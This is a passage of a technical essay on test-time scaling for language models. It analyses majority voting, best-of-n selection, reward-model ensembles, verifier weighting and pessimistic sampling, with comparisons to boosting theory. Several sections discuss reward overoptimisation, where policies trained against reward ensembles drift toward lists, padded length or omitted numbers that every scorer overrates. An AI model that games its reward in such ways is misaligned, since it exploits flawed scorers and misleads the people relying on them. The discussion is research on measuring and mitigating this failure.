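| Komiyama and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B | AIME 2025 | 74.4% | 90.0% | Infinite (estimated) |
| Komiyama and colleagues | Qwen3-30B | MATH-500 | 95.4% | 96.0% | Infinite (estimated) |

The single-answer scores in the first three rows come from greedy decoding, and those in the other rows are averages over random samples. The difference can matter. On a set of algebra questions, the smallest model in the 2022 study was right 19.7% of the time with one random sample and 23.6% with greedy decoding. A vote of five samples was right 24.9% of the time.

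Most of the gain from majority voting in 2022 came from the first five or ten samples. Weighting each vote by the model's own probability for the solution, adjusted for length, did not help. PaLM scored 74.1% on GSM8K with these weights and 74.4% without them. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested newer ways of weighting votes by confidence. None significantly beat the plain vote in any of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model.

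Strong models gain less from voting on easy tests. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) points out that if a model solves 98% of MATH-500 in one attempt, one sample is enough for most problems. On harder questions, as in the AIME results, voting can still add more than ten points.

### How fast the vote settles

Suppose the model's likeliest answer has probability *p*₁ and the runner-up has probability *p*₂, with a gap of Δ = *p*₁ − *p*₂. To compare the likeliest answer with one rival, count a sample as +1 if it gives the likeliest answer, −1 if it gives the rival and 0 otherwise. The expected count per sample is at least Δ. The rival can win only if the average over *n* samples is zero or less, and by Hoeffding's inequality, a form of the Chernoff bound, the probability of this is at most

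e^(−*n*Δ²/2).

If the most likely answer has one rival and leads it by Δ in probability, 2 ln(1/δ)/Δ² samples keep the probability that the vote misses the most likely answer below δ. With *k* rivals, the same number of samples keeps that probability below *k*δ, where Δ is the lead over the closest rival. If a model gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30%, the bound gives 38 samples for 95% certainty that the vote returns the first, although about 15 are enough. If the split is 51% to 49%, the bound gives about 15,000.

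*Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) gives the same formula and proves that in the worst case voting needs on the order of 1/Δ² samples, compared with 1/Δ for best-of-n. The paper presents this as support for the finding that best-of-n is generally more accurate. But the advantage depends on a scorer that reliably identifies right answers. With the scorer that Montgomery and colleagues trained, best-of-32 was less accurate than a majority vote over 32 answers on three of four test sets and only 0.4 points better on the fourth, GPQA.

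As the number of samples grows, a majority vote tends toward the model's most likely answer, whether or not that answer is correct. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) describes the vote as an estimate of the model's own answer distribution. In its experiments, the share of majority votes that returned the model's most likely answer approached 100% as the number of samples increased.

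Majority voting can reduce accuracy when the model's most common answer is wrong. On one fact-checking question in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time. With 200 samples, the bound puts the probability that the correct verdict gets at least as many votes as the wrong one below 1%, compared with the 34% chance that a single sample is correct.

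### The same step as in the margin proof

If we replace AdaBoost's voting weights with a model's answer probabilities, we can define a margin for a question just as we do for a training example. The margin equals Δ when the most likely answer is right and is negative when the most likely answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues define a question's difficulty as the negative of this margin.

The 1998 margin proof takes the same step when it replaces AdaBoost's full vote with a small vote of *N* randomly drawn base classifiers. The probability that the small vote's margin is too high by more than θ/2 is at most e^(−*N*θ²/8). With Δ = θ/2, this bound is e^(−*N*Δ²/2), the same as for sampled answers. Later proofs keep this step. Larsen and Schalburg prove it with Hoeffding's inequality, and *Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting* (2020) describes it as randomly rounding the full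 vote to a member of a finite list.

| Margin proof | Voting over answers |
|---|---|
| An item to classify | A question |
| The full weighted vote | The model's answer distribution |
| A base classifier drawn at random | A sampled answer |
| The small vote, which exists only in the proof | The vote that the system actually takes |

The proof for boosting has a second step, which connects margins on labelled training data to errors on new data. Voting over sampled answers uses no labelled data and has no such step, so the bound guarantees only that the vote agrees with the model's most common answer.

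### Easy and hard questions together

Suppose every question has two options. On half of the questions the model is right with probability 0.7, and on the other half with probability 0.4. The table gives the accuracy of the vote.

| Samples | Questions at 0.7 | Questions at 0.4 | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 35.2% | 56.8% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 24.7% | 58.4% |
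| 21 | 97.4% | 17.4% | 57.4% |
| 51 | 99.9% | 7.4% | 53.6% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 2.1% | 51.0% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |

To see why accuracy peaks at 11, consider what two extra samples can change. With an odd number *n* of votes, they reverse the result only if one option leads by a single vote and both new samples go to the other. If the model is right with probability *p*, the net change in accuracy is

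*C* · (*p*(1 − *p*))^*M* · (2*p* − 1),

where *M* = (*n* + 1)/2 and *C* is the number of ways to choose *M* items out of *n*, which is the same for all questions. The gain on the easier questions is proportional to 0.4 × 0.21^*M* and the loss on the harder ones to 0.2 × 0.24^*M*. The gain is larger at first, but it shrinks faster because the votes on the easier questions are less close and settle sooner. Going from 9 to 11 samples still helps slightly, and going from 11 to 13 hurts.

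Chen and colleagues derived a formula for the best number of samples, which gives 10.4 here. Their theorem on the shape of the curve swaps two conditions, so it would wrongly class this example as one where accuracy only rises. Accuracy rises and then falls if the easier questions are further from an even split than the harder ones and make up enough of the total, which here means more than 36%. In Chen and colleagues' simulation of questions at 0.65 and 0.1, accuracy fell and then rose.

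Their measurements on real questions fit this account. They used GPT-3.5 on four multiple-choice tests and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. On 500 fact-checking questions, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of samples increased from 2 to 1,000. When they separated the questions by whether the model's most common answer was right, accuracy rose on the questions where it was right and fell on the rest.

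The decline resembles the one in the gold-model experiment but has a different cause. Best-of-n gets worse when it finds rare answers that the scorer overrates, but voting has no scorer, and rare answers matter less in a larger vote. In the example, voting eventually does worse than a single sample as the number of votes grows, because a single sample gets 40% of the harder questions right by luck and a large vote gets almost none of them right. The decline isn't overfitting to training data either, since voting doesn't fit anything to data.

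A system that could recognise the harder questions could take a single sample on those and vote on the rest. Agreement among the samples is the obvious signal, and Wang and colleagues found it closely correlated with accuracy on GSM8K. But in the example, the most common answer gets 70% of the votes on the easier questions and 60% on the harder ones, a difference that is hard to detect from a few samples.

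*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) looked for a signal that predicts when voting will help on hard science problems. For small models, a majority vote over 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on most of these problems. Neither the agreement among a few samples nor the model's uncertainty about its word choices in them could identify the problems on which voting would help.

Step-by-step reasoning may make agreement among sampled answers weaker evidence that they are correct. Althoubi compared the same models with reasoning mode on and off, using about 75,000 samples in total. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on.

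### The limit of infinitely many votes

Komiyama and colleagues study majority voting in the limit of infinitely many samples. In that limit the vote on each question is no longer random, so a model's accuracy is the share of questions on which its most common answer is right. They estimate this limiting accuracy for 11 open models from at least 80 answers per question.

When there are many possible answers, a majority vote can be right even if most samples are wrong, which is impossible with two options. On Problem 13 of AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-20B was right in only 17 of 85 attempts, but the correct answer, 204, was still its most common one because the wrong answers were scattered. On Problem 30, it was right in 14 of 85 attempts, but a wrong answer, 188, was more common. It solved Problem 14 three times and Problem 15 never. Voting fails on these three problems, so its limit is 27 of the exam's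 30 problems, or 90%, compared with 74.4% accuracy for a single answer.

To approach the limit with fewer samples, Komiyama and colleagues vary the number of samples per question. After each answer, their method computes a ratio measuring how much better the counts so far fit the hypothesis that the current leader is the model's true most common answer than the hypothesis that it is not. It reserves some probability for answers that have not yet appeared. Sampling stops when the ratio passes a threshold or after 100 samples. On MATH-500 with GPT-OSS-20B, an average of three samples matched the accuracy of a fixed ten, and an average of about ten matched a fixed hundred. The amount of generated text fell by less, because the method mostly stops early on easy questions, which have short solutions.

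The rule tests whether the leading answer is common, so it also stops early when a model keeps repeating the same wrong answer. Komiyama and colleagues prove that the number of samples the rule needs grows with 1/Δ², which is consistent with the bound for a fixed number of samples.

### Testing the claim that voting is robust

Komiyama and colleagues describe majority voting as "robust to reward hacking" and see little risk in adding samples, whereas selection by a reward model can get worse as samples are added. Their comparison cannot settle this because it uses only five samples per question, and overoptimisation usually takes more. On AIME 2025 with GPT-OSS-20B, majority voting was right 85.4% of the time, and no other practical method exceeded 82.9%. With Qwen3-30B, two reward models reached 89.4% and majority voting reached 88.8%, a difference well within the margin of error.

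Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran a much longer test in *Large Language Monkeys*, drawing 10,000 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 128 MATH problems. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer among the samples, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They also tried a plain vote, best-of-n with a reward model, and a vote weighted by that model's scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement among the three methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Iyengar reanalysed the samples and found that the plain vote stalled near 43%. At 10,000 samples, the pool contained a right answer to 126 of the 128 problems, but the vote returned one for only about 55.

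The vote did improve on a single sample, which was right 27% of the time on average. But 44 of the problems were ones the model almost never solved. If it solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, coverage on that problem is 63% with 100 samples and practically 100% with 10,000. The right answer still gets only 1% of the votes, so it loses to any wrong answer that is more common.

Some of those rare right answers may have been lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K solutions with correct answers and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them, but did not report such a check for MATH. The tiny model Pythia-160M solved 0.27% of MATH problems in one attempt and reached 57% coverage with 10,000 samples, which suggests that guessing contributes to coverage on MATH. The 55-point gap for Llama-3 may therefore overstate the possible gain from a better selection method.

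The claim that voting is robust holds only in a limited sense. A large vote excludes rare wrong answers, even those a reward model would score highly, but it also excludes rare right ones. On these MATH problems, best-of-n with the reward model also levelled off, so they don't show voting holding up while reward-model selection collapses. On Chen and colleagues' fact-checking questions, voting got worse with more samples. Komiyama and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions.

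The gap is also smaller for some newer models. In 85 attempts, GPT-OSS-20B found at least one correct answer for 29 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, but its limit under majority voting was 27.

With few samples, most of the vote's mistakes occur when none of the samples has the right answer. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that majority votes over nine GPT-4.1-mini samples chose a wrong answer on 28.4% of problems. Problems where the vote was wrong but the nine samples included the right answer made up only 6.6% of the total. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) calls it a rescue when another method replaces a wrong majority answer with a right one, and a regression when it does the opposite. With these figures, a method that picks from the same nine samples could rescue at most 6.6% of problems, and regressions on about one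 in eleven of the vote's right answers would cancel that entire gain.

### Votes that nobody fits to labels

AdaBoost fits its votes to labelled data, and each round concentrates on the mistakes of earlier rounds. Majority voting gives each sampled answer an equal vote, without fitting the votes to labels. Later samples don't correct earlier ones, so the hundredth is as likely to repeat a common mistake as the first.

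AdaBoost can turn a negative margin into a positive one by adding rounds, whereas drawing more samples gives a more precise estimate of a question's margin without changing it. In Breiman's terms, voting over samples removes variance but not bias, while boosting can also reduce bias, as it did with stumps.

Voting comes closer to boosting when several models take part and labelled questions determine their weights. Komiyama and colleagues draw each answer from a model chosen at random according to these weights. For each question, the weights under which the right answer wins form a region with flat sides, and the researchers use an optimisation program to search for a point that lies in as many regions as possible. Many points usually tie, so they choose the one that maximises the smallest margin on the questions the vote gets right. Arc-gv does much the same with its training examples,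 but Komiyama and colleagues want larger margins so that a finite vote needs fewer samples to reach the result of an infinite one.

In a test on AIME 2025, 70% of the answers came from GPT-OSS-20B and 30% from Phi-4-reasoning. With unlimited samples, majority voting would score 90.0% using GPT-OSS-20B alone, 83.3% using Phi-4-reasoning alone, and 93.3% using the mixture. The mixture scored higher because Phi-4-reasoning's most common answer to Problem 30 was right. A single answer from the mixture would be right only about 71% of the time, less often than one from GPT-OSS-20B alone. Mixing helps only if the models make different mistakes, and they often don't. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the rates at which Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B solved each of 128 MATH problems.

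The gain from 90.0% to 93.3% amounts to one problem. Fitted weights can also overfit in the ordinary sense. When the researchers learned weights from only five AIME 2025 problems, the ensemble did little more than approach the limit of the best single model. They also fitted weights on AIME 2024 for all 165 combinations of three models and tested them on AIME 2025. The ensemble matched or beat its best member in 106 cases and did worse in the other 59.

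## Combining several scorers

Averaging several scorers before choosing an answer might protect best-of-n the way voting among varied trees protects AdaBoost. But a voted classifier labels whatever items it is given, whereas best-of-n searches for the answers with the highest average score, including any that all the scorers overrate.

The earlier example with normal distributions shows how much shared errors matter. Quality and error each had a variance of 1, and the highest-scoring of 100 answers had an average quality of 1.77. Now suppose that *k* scorers each have an error variance of 1 and that any two scorers' errors have a correlation of ρ. The error in their average score has a variance of ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*, so the winner's average quality is

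2.51 / √(1 + ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*).

| Scorers | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 5 | 2.29 | 1.98 | 1.81 |
| Unlimited | 2.51 | 2.05 | 1.82 |

If the scorers' errors are independent, combining enough imperfect scorers works as well as using a perfect one. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, five scorers already provide about three quarters of the possible gain from combining, and at a correlation of 0.9, combining scorers gains almost nothing.

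### Ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with ensembles of five reward models. All five started from the same pretrained model and used the same training data, differing only in their random seeds, which set the initial values of the output layer and the order of the data.

The researchers combined the five scores in three ways: they took the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In this made-up example the multiple is one half.

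| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Poor, overrated by one model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.5 |
| Poor, overrated by all | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 4.0 |

Between the first two answers, the mean picks the poor one and the two more cautious rules pick the sound one. All three rules fail once the third answer is added to the pool.

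Coste and colleagues sampled up to 12,500 answers per prompt. The gold score never fell with the two cautious rules, and it fell with the mean only when they had reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. All three rules ended about 30% ahead of single reward models with clean labels and up to about 75% ahead with noisy ones. Four reward models usually did about as well as five.

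These results suggested that ensembles had nearly solved the problem for best-of-n. But the labels came from another reward model, with random noise added. Real annotators can share a preference, such as one for long answers, and every reward model trained on their choices can learn it.

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used human preference data to test how different an ensemble's members need to be. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then turned each one into five reward models. They could then compare ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model with ensembles whose members did not.

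The reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out comparisons. The largest ones for summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of the same 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

Best-of-n with one of these reward models beat an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. An ensemble with shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and one with separate pretraining to 90%. The larger model was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some errors with the ensembles. With PaLM 2, a separate language model, as the judge, separate pretraining was still better for summaries. On assistant dialogue, there was no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble, though both beat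 single reward models.

Eisenstein and colleagues used at most 64 samples in best-of-n, probably too few for the true reward to fall. The clearest failures came with reinforcement learning, which can move a model much further from its starting point. In the assistant's preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training against an ensemble, about half of the model's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length in one task, while in another, which rewarded factual consistency, they became shorter and left out numbers. All members of each ensemble rewarded these changes, so disagreement between them could not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way to answers far from their training data.

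*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one reward model with three output layers reduced overoptimisation about as well as three separate reward models. This experiment also used reinforcement learning. Such an ensemble needs much less compute, but its members share almost all their parameters and so presumably make most of the same errors.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on what averaging reward models can achieve. It considers models drawn independently from some distribution, such as repeated training runs with new seeds. As the number of models *k* grows, the true reward the ensemble achieves approaches the true reward achievable with the average score over all possible runs, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√*k*. The ensemble approaches the ideal result if that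 average score is the true reward, but it keeps any bias the average has.

The theorem covers the best possible model trained with a KL penalty, not best-of-n. It also gives little guidance about how many reward models are enough, because the constant in front of 1/√*k* can be as large as about 5 billion when scores lie between −1 and 1 and the penalty strength is 0.1.

### Verifiers that check different things

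Scorers that check different aspects of an answer may share fewer errors. In *Multi-Agent Verification*, Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025) prompted Gemini-1.5-Flash and GPT-4o-mini to act as 20 verifiers. Each verifier checks one aspect, such as logic or unit conversions, by a set method, such as going through the steps or rephrasing the solution. It then approves or rejects the answer. The system samples n answers and returns the one with the most approvals. Counting approvals also removes the need to put the scores of unrelated reward models on a common scale.

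In one example, five verifiers examined a wrong solution to a mathematics problem. One approved it without working through the steps. Another was asked to check unit conversions and approved the solution because it contained none. The other three found the mistake.

Lifshitz and colleagues tested the method with 16 answers per question from eight models on four sets of questions. It beat majority voting in 25 of the 32 comparisons and best-of-16 with a single reward model in 21. They also drew 256 answers per question from Gemini-1.5-Flash on MATH problems. Single answers were right 52.7% of the time. Majority voting and the single reward model levelled off near 61%, while the combined verifiers reached 69%. The simpler methods did better when compute was limited, because the combined method calls every verifier on every answer.

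The researchers used labelled questions to choose a subset of verifiers for each test. Using all 20 instead lowered accuracy by up to four points on the two tests where they tried it. On the same two tests, the chosen verifiers usually beat the best single verifier asked the same number of times. The one exception was GPQA with answers from Gemini-1.5-Pro, where repeating the best verifier scored six points higher. With only 100 questions, that difference could easily be due to chance.

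### Weighting verifiers without labels

A plain average gives a poor verifier as much influence as a good one. Labelled answers make it easy to measure which verifiers deserve more weight. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the weights from how often the verifiers agree.

A verifier's verdict is +1 if it accepts an answer and −1 if it rejects it. Its advantage over chance is 2π − 1, where π is the average of its accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones. If half of the answers are right and the verifiers' mistakes are independent once we know whether an answer is right, the covariance between two verifiers' verdicts is the product of their advantages.

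If three verifiers have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%, their advantages are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. The covariances are 0.48 between the first and second, 0.16 between the first and third, and 0.12 between the second and third. From these we can recover the first verifier's advantage without any labels:

√(0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12) = 0.8.

The square root leaves the sign open, so we also have to assume that most verifiers beat chance.

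This calculation can give wrong estimates when verifiers make the same mistakes. If shared mistakes raise the covariance between the second and third verifiers from 0.12 to 0.20, the estimated accuracies become 81%, 89% and 63%. The second verifier now appears better than the first, because the calculation counts agreement on mistakes as evidence of accuracy.

Lee and colleagues tested a 2015 method by Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger that relies on such independence, and it did worse than a plain average in seven of ten settings. FUSE first converts the scores into verdicts, using thresholds that make the verdicts look as independent as possible on a test that needs no labels. It then estimates each verifier's accuracy and, from that, the probability that each answer is right. Finally, it fits a weighted combination of the original scores to these probabilities and returns the answer with the highest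 combined score.

The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. The tests with Llama models used 100 samples per question and up to 33 verifiers. The other two tests used 50 samples, with seven verifiers for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, and nine for problems adapted from the Mathematical Olympiad shortlist.

| Questions and model | One answer | Average score | FUSE | Coverage |
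|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Llama 70B | 42.9 | 60.1 | 66.8 | 81.0 |
| GPQA, Llama 8B | 28.3 | 37.8 | 40.5 | 95.2 |
| MATH-500, Llama 70B | 78.0 | 92.4 | 92.8 | 98.6 |
| MATH-500, Llama 8B | 49.9 | 75.2 | 83.9 | 99.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3 Pro | 52.1 | 51.4 | 54.3 | 100 |
| Olympiad shortlist, Qwen3-30B | 53.3 | 63.8 | 63.8 | Not given |

On the Olympiad problems, the verifiers were about equally good and made nearly independent mistakes, so a plain average was close to the best combination. On Humanity's Last Exam, the plain average did slightly worse than picking an answer at random. FUSE did better but still chose a wrong answer on almost half of the questions. Coverage was 100% there only because Lee and colleagues had left out questions with no right answer among the samples.

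Across the ten settings with Llama models, FUSE won 19 of 30 comparisons against three methods that had labels for 5% of the questions. It therefore seems a reasonable substitute for a small labelled set, though not for better verifiers.

### When more judgements lower the ceiling

A majority of several judgements seems safer than one, but it can make wrong answers a larger share of those accepted. The precision ceiling, the share of accepted answers that are right, depends on the ratio between the rates at which the verifier accepts wrong and right answers. Let *F*ₖ and *T*ₖ be those rates when acceptance takes a majority of *k* judgements, with *k* odd. Iyengar proves that *k* judgements lower the ceiling, compared with one, exactly when

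*F*ₖ/*F*₁ > *T*ₖ/*T*₁.

The rate of false acceptances has to grow by a larger factor than the rate of true acceptances.

Suppose half of all answers are right, and 60% of the wrong ones look plausible. Each judgement accepts a plausible wrong answer with probability 0.8 and never accepts the other wrong answers. The table compares two cases that differ only in how often a single judgement accepts a right answer.

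| | One judgement | Majority of nine | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, both cases | 48% | 59% | × 1.23 |
| Right answers accepted, first case | 90% | 99.9% | × 1.11 |
| Precision ceiling, first case | 65% | 63% | |
| Right answers accepted, second case | 70% | 90% | × 1.29 |
| Precision ceiling, second case | 59% | 61% | |

In the first case, judges already accept most right answers, so a majority vote mainly raises the acceptance rate of plausible wrong ones. In the second, there is more room to raise the acceptance rate of right answers, and the ceiling rises.

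Iyengar measured these rates using eight language models to judge answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On MATH-500, at least six judges approved a third of the 11,015 wrong answers. Replacing one judgement with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers (a factor of 1.052) and from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers (a factor of 1.026). The condition for harm held on the pooled data because acceptance of wrong answers rose by the larger factor.

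Using nine judgements lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling hardly changed, and the success rate moved by only −0.3 to +0.1 points. On GPQA, the majority accepted wrong answers a quarter less often than a single judgement did and right answers 7% more often. With 64 samples per question, this raised the success rate by 4.8 points.

Judgements also use computation that could generate more samples. Extra judgements helped on GPQA, but when each one took as much computation as a sample, always using nine scored 3.8 points below the best allocation, and always using one scored 2.6 points below it.

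Combined scores do not transfer reliably either. Lee and colleagues report that Weaver, an earlier method that uses some labels to weight verifiers, reaches 66.4% on GPQA with the Llama 70B answers. Iyengar chose answers by the scores in Weaver's published data and reached only about 43%, no better than choosing at random. The reason for such a large difference is unclear.

### Amplifying a weak comparison

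*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) examines whether repetition can amplify a weak ability to recognise good answers, much as boosting amplifies weak classifiers, but without further training.

The procedure samples n candidates and asks critics to accept or reject each one. A single rejection removes a candidate. A comparator, a language model that picks the better of two candidates, then votes several times on every remaining pair. The candidate that beats the most others becomes the output. In principle the procedure can also choose each step of a solution, but in the experiments it mostly chose among finished answers.

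Sampling alone cannot make combining scorers work. Suppose the reference model produces 100 different answers equally often, and 99 of them are good. The samples contain no information about which answer is bad, so a comparator without other evidence cannot reliably prefer a good answer to the bad one. Sunkaraneni and colleagues call the missing property identifiability. It requires that, for some σ above zero, the comparator chooses the good candidate from every good–bad pair with probability at least ½ + σ.

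Suppose also that each sample is good with probability at least α, and that a critic rejects a bad candidate with probability at least β and never rejects a good one. With *m* critic calls per candidate and *r* independent votes per pair, the probability of failure is at most

(1 − α)^*n* + *n*²(1 − β)^*m* e^(−2*r*σ²).

The first term covers pools without a good candidate, and the second covers mistakes in selection. With eight candidates, no useful critics and a comparator that is right 60% of the time, getting the second term below 1% takes 439 votes per pair. The real system needed far fewer votes. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified was 75.5% with one vote per pair and 76.2% with three.

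| Test | One answer | Selected answer | Coverage | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4 nano | 67.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 78% |
| MATH, two hardest levels | 48.8% | 71.2% | 75.0% | 85% |
| Hard formal proofs from miniF2F | 19.5% | 25.0% | 32.3% | 43% |

The gain on formal proofs could be due to chance (p = 0.064). Another experiment kept the candidates fixed and changed only the information given to the comparator. For patches written by Qwen3.6-27B, access to the code repository raised σ from 0.04 to 0.09 and the success rate from 67.0% to 69.6%. This is good evidence that identifiability limits the result, because coverage stayed at 79.2%. In other tests, a simple rule beat a weak judge, and a comparator that favoured wrong answers did worse than no selection.

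The term e^(−2*r*σ²) has a close counterpart in boosting. Freund and Schapire showed that if every base classifier has a weighted error of at most ½ − γ, AdaBoost's training error after *T* rounds is at most e^(−2*T*γ²). Both methods start from a small advantage over chance, and the bound on error falls exponentially as votes are added.

However, they need the advantage in different places. Consider a comparator that is always right on 60% of pairs and always wrong on the other 40%. It beats chance on average, but repeating its votes never corrects a mistake. AdaBoost can make progress with a base classifier that errs in the same pattern, because reweighting the examples makes the next base classifier focus on those mistakes.

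Boosting needs labels to reweight examples, and Sunkaraneni and colleagues' selector has none. Their system uses the same model and comparator for every call, without adjusting either to correct earlier mistakes. For 105 of the 118 unsolved issues on SWE-bench Verified, none of the eight candidate patches was correct. Doubling the candidates to 16 produced a correct patch for only one more issue, raising coverage from 79.0% to 79.2%.

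FUSE is closer to boosting in that it fits the weights of its vote, but its targets come from the verifiers. If most of them accept the same wrong answer, FUSE is likely to treat that answer as probably right and favour the verifiers that accepted it. AdaBoost, which trains on true labels, would treat their verdict as a mistake to correct.

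## The dispute over whether best-of-n is good enough

Overoptimisation could mean that best-of-n is a poor way to use a scorer, or only that people choose n badly. Two papers that share an author, Adam Block, reach different conclusions. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proved that best-of-n can do worse than another method, whatever the value of n, and proposed a replacement. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proved that best-of-n is close to optimal if n is well chosen. The two papers measure success differently, and neither removes the need to choose n.

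### What a given scorer allows

Huang and colleagues measure a selection method against a comparison model, one prompt at a time. The comparison model can be any model that gives better answers than the reference model. The method's regret is the comparison model's average true reward minus the method's. Two quantities limit how small the regret can be.

One is the scorer's mean squared error, written ε² here. It is the average of (score − true reward)² over the reference model's answers. The other is the coverage coefficient,

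*C* = average of π\*(*y*)/π_ref(*y*) over the comparison model's answers *y*,

where π\*(*y*) and π_ref(*y*) are the probabilities of *y* under the comparison model and the reference model. Suppose the reference model is right 5% of the time, and the comparison model gives only those right answers, in the same proportions. Each of them is then 20 times as likely as before, so *C* is 20.

For any selection method, however many samples it draws, there is a problem on which its regret is at least

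¼√(*C*ε²).

To see where the square root comes from, suppose the reference model's answers fall into 100 equally likely groups and the scorer gives every answer the same score. The score is correct for 99 groups, but the answers in the remaining group are better by 0.1. The mean squared error, ε², is 0.1²/100, or 0.0001. A comparison model that answers only from the better group has a coverage coefficient, *C*, of 100, so √(*C*ε²) is 0.1. No selection method can identify the better group, so each will typically have a regret of about 0.1.

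### Two costs of best-of-n

If scores and true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound that Huang and colleagues proved for best-of-n is, without constants and logarithms,

regret ≤ *C*/*n* + √(*n*ε²).

The first term reflects the risk that the pool contains nothing as good as the comparison model's answers, and it shrinks as *n* grows. The second is the loss from overoptimisation. Best-of-n can make an answer at most *n* times as likely as the reference model does, because it draws only *n* answers. The scorer's mean squared error on the answers that best-of-n returns is therefore at most *n*ε², and its average error is at most √(*n*ε²).

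With *C* = 10 and ε = 0.01, both terms equal 0.1 at n = 100. At n = 10,000, the second term is 1, the whole range of the reward. This is possible because a scorer with ε = 0.01 could overrate one answer in 10,000 by a full point, and best-of-10,000 would draw such an answer 63% of the time.

The best n is of order (*C*/ε)^(2/3), which gives a regret of order (*C*ε²)^(1/3). In the example this is 0.1, while √(*C*ε²) is 0.032. Huang and colleagues also proved that best-of-n cannot do better in general, because for every n there is a problem with a small coverage coefficient on which its regret is at least of order ε^(2/3). If a better scorer reduces ε by a factor of 10, the limit for all methods also falls by a factor of 10, but the limit for best-of-n falls by a factor of only 4.6.

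Best-of-n does much better if no answer is far more likely under the comparison model than under the reference model. Let *C*∞ be the largest factor by which the comparison model raises any answer's probability over the reference model's. The first term then becomes e^(−*n*/*C*∞), and an n of about *C*∞ ln(1/ε) brings the regret close to √(*C*∞ε²). However, *C*∞ can be much larger than *C*. If the comparison model raises the probability of one answer from one in a million to one in a thousand and barely changes the rest, *C* is about 2 but *C*∞ is 1,000.

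### A separate setting for caution

In best-of-n, a larger n both finds better answers and relies more heavily on the scorer. Huang and colleagues designed a method, InferenceTimePessimism, that controls these separately. The number of samples is still n, and a second setting, β, controls how cautiously the method uses the scores. It works as follows:

1. Draw n answers from the reference model and score them.
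2. Find the cut-off λ for which the average of max(score − λ, 0)/β over these answers is 1.
3. Draw n more answers and consider them one at a time. Reject any answer that scores below λ. Accept an answer with score *s* with probability (*s* − λ)/(*R* − λ), where *R* is the highest possible score.
4. Return the first accepted answer. If there is none, return one more sample from the reference model without checking its score.

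We can try this on the ticket problem, where the right answer was €37.50. The six sampled answers had scores of 0.35, 0.80, 0.30, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.95, and the highest-scoring answer, €30, was wrong. With β = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.58. The method accepts the answer scoring 0.95 with probability 88%, the one scoring 0.80 with probability 52% and the one scoring 0.60 with probability 4%. The table gives the probability of returning each answer if the reference model produces these six solutions equally often and n is large.

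| β | €37.50 (right) | €30 | €40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 61% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 48% | 38% | 14% |
| Very large | 33% | 17% | 50% |

A very small β gives the same result as best-of-n, and a very large one amounts to choosing at random.

The method helps more when the overrated answer is rare. With scores between 0 and 1, its target distribution makes no answer more than 1/β + 1 times as likely as it is under the reference model. If β is 0.1, an overrated answer that the reference model gives one time in a million has a probability of at most 11 in a million, however large n is. Best-of-n with a million samples would draw that answer at least once 63% of the time.

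This distribution is the one that maximises

average score − (β/2)(*C*_π − 1),

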